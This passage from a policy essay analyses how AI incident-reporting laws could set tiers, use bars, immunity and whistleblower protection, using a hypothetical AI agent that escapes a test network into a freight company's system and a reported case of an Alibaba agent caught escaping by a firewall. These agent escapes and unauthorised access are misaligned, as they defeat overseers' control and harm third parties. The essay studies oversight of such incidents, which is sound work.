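The calculation so far assumes that the freight company does not learn of the intrusion from the report. That helps the developer but hurts the freight company, which can't change its password or warn its customers. SAFE would avoid this by having members tell customers about a "credible" data exposure within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Linux Foundation also lists timely notice to affected organisations among the exchange's principles.

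A warning makes a lawsuit more likely, even if the freight company never sees the report. If it raises the chance of private claims from 10% to 50%, those claims cost the developer $7.5 million on average. None of the four designs then makes reporting cheaper than silence, because none removes the underlying liability. To change that, the fine for not filing would have to exceed $55 million, or the chance of finding a hidden incident would have to rise to about 36%.

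Legislators could reduce the cost by keeping the warning secret or by limiting the freight company's right to sue, but either would put the burden on the freight company, which did nothing wrong. It would be fairer to raise the chance of detection, perhaps by requiring developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and letting inspectors compare them with the reports. Even if a use bar stops a report from adding to the evidence against a developer, it can't offset the risk of a lawsuit once the victim discovers it has a claim.

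### Who decides which tier a report belongs to

The tables show how much a developer can gain by relabelling a mandatory report as voluntary. A legislature can reduce this problem by not letting developers choose the label. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which Wei and Heim describe, gives people a single place to report chemical spills, railroad accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and sends each report to the right agency. An AI office could likewise accept a single form and decide whether the report is mandatory or voluntary.

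Central classification works well with the equal and conditional designs, because the developer does not have to predict how its report will be classified before filing. It helps less with the other designs. Under the voluntary-only design, the developer would have to send its admissions to the office that decides whether they are protected. The law could instead protect any report that the developer reasonably believed was voluntary when it filed. That would reassure honest developers, but it would also encourage lawyers to look for reasonable grounds to doubt that a report was required.

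Clearer thresholds would help under every design. The invented law could require a report whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, whether or not it copies anything. The developer can establish by Monday afternoon that the agent did so. GovAI's recommendation to include near misses would have a similar effect. But moving more incidents into the mandatory tier leaves fewer for the voluntary tier to protect. Under the voluntary-only design, a near miss that had full protection one year could lose it all the next if the legislature broadened the duty to report.

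### When harm appears later

Suppose the developer concludes on Thursday that the agent probably did not copy the file, and reports voluntarily. Three weeks later, criminals offer the freight company's customer records for sale. The harm is now significant, and the law requires a report.

If the original report lost its protection at this point, developers could never rely on the voluntary tier, because they can't know what harm will follow. A better rule would judge the report by what the developer knew when it filed. Discovering the records would then start a new 72-hour deadline for a mandatory update. Wei and Heim favour phased reporting for severe incidents, with a short first report and later amendments. The same form could serve both tiers.

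Under the voluntary-only design, the first report is protected, but a frank explanation in the update of how the file got out is not. The developer therefore has a good reason to put everything useful in the first report and almost nothing in the update, just as hospital staff in Kentucky can save their criticism for the protected analysis. The conditional design treats both reports alike, so it gives the developer no reason to divide its account this way.

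Evidence may disappear in the meantime. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, but that someone could compromise an agent so gradually that nobody notices before the period ends. A voluntary report should therefore trigger a duty to preserve the logs. Without that duty, a developer could report in January and delete its logs in August. When the harm emerged in September, the freight company would have a protected report and no other evidence.

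### Immunity for the same mistake twice

Immunity can make it cheaper for a developer to leave a security flaw in place than to fix it. Suppose securing the test network properly would cost $3 million, and another agent would certainly get out if the developer didn't do it. Without immunity, a developer that reported the second intrusion would expect to pay the $5 million penalty and $1.5 million in private claims, so the repair would save it $3.5 million. With immunity, the second intrusion would cost it only $1.5 million, and a developer that cared only about money would leave the network open.

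The FAA's waiver requires pilots to have a five-year clean record, which would be a very strict condition for a company. A developer may run thousands of tests with many separate teams, and one team's mistake would leave all of them without immunity for five years and with less reason to report anything.

The FAA's test for airlines, which is whether earlier violations had the same root cause, is a better model. An AI law could refuse immunity for a second escape through the same unsecured network but grant it for an unrelated failure. It could also make immunity depend on completing the repair by an agreed date. A developer would still have some reason to misdescribe the cause of the second escape to make it look new. Independent investigators, whom both GovAI and Dixon and Frase recommend for the more serious incidents, could check the developer's account.

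The engineer's email shows that a manager knew about the open connection and left it, so the developer did more than make a mistake. The equal design could borrow European aviation law's exception for serious disregard of an obvious risk, which would allow a fine in the worst cases. But the exception would also give the developer a reason to leave the email out of its report, since the email proves the disregard.

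### The engineer

As described, none of the four designs protects the engineer. The use bars keep the developer's report out of court, and the immunity saves the developer $5 million, but none of them stops her manager from dismissing her for writing the email. She could also become the easiest person to blame if the report attributes the incident to a configuration error.

Wei and Heim cite research finding that fear of identification, reprisals and reputational damage is one of the main reasons individuals do not report incidents. They note that the FAA runs some of its voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. An AI engineer has no union representative on a review committee to argue that her mistake was honest, so an AI law would have to protect her directly from retaliation and, if it can penalise individuals, give her immunity of her own.

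She also needs a way to report without her employer's approval. Suppose she contacts the regulator on Tuesday, while the company is still considering whether the incident counts. If the company lost its protection because of her report, her colleagues would have a reason to stop the next engineer from speaking. If it kept its protection whatever it did, it could escape the penalty without disclosing anything itself. A reasonable compromise is to let the company keep its protection if it files its own complete report by the original deadline. The regulator should not tell the company about her report before then, because that would show the company which facts it could no longer hide.

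### The case against protecting large developers

Some people would reject all four designs because they protect the companies that need protection least. A pilot who reports a mistake risks losing their livelihood, but a large AI developer can afford the $20 million. The developer also chose to run the test and profits from the model. If it does not pay for the harm, the freight company and its customers will.

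Justin Philip Flores, responding to Accascina's article on CircleID, thought lawmakers and voters would be reluctant to offer AI companies the pilots' bargain, especially after the summer's disclosures. He gave the example of ROME, an AI agent at the Chinese company Alibaba. A cloud firewall caught it escaping, and the team training it at first took this for an ordinary security incident. The developers then mentioned the episode as an anecdote in a much longer paper, and the press overlooked it for months. More broadly, he complained that the public knew nothing about such incidents until the companies chose to disclose them.

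Protection could also bring regulators and developers too close together. Wei and Heim observe that the FAA's voluntary programmes depend on close cooperation with the industry, and that similar cooperation in AI may raise concerns about regulatory capture, in which an agency starts to serve the companies it oversees. Secret reports would make capture harder for outsiders to notice. Accascina's answer is to keep individual reports confidential but publish the lessons, with narrow exceptions that someone other than the company can review.

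The main reply is that Flores's complaint also supports some protection. If outsiders can't see an incident, threatening to punish the developer has little effect, because the developer doesn't expect to be caught. In the example, the freight company has a 10% chance of finding out if the developer says nothing. A use bar leaves the freight company with the same logs, emails and witnesses it would have had without the report, which is roughly the test the Supreme Court applied to road safety data. If the regulator also warns the freight company, the company is better off than if the developer had kept silent.

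This reply is much stronger for a use bar than for immunity. A use bar withholds evidence that might never have existed without it, but immunity gives up a penalty for conduct the legislature has already decided to punish. Supporters of immunity have to show that the extra reports are worth the lost deterrence, and the experience of pilots does not show that for companies.

Opponents can also propose making incidents harder to hide. If inspectors and preserved logs made discovery almost certain, the fine alone would be enough to make the developer file an unprotected report. This would avoid any concession to the company, but the government would have to examine a great deal of confidential material about the most advanced models. The logs would also record what happened but not why, so the developer could still give a guarded explanation.

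A pilot of the kind GovAI recommends could test these claims without committing the government to permanent protection. The regulator could offer some developers a use bar for a year, keep the penalties in place, and check their reports against the logs they had to preserve. Comparing them with developers that had the same duty but no use bar would help show whether the protection improved the reports. Because there are so few frontier developers, the result might depend heavily on one or two companies.
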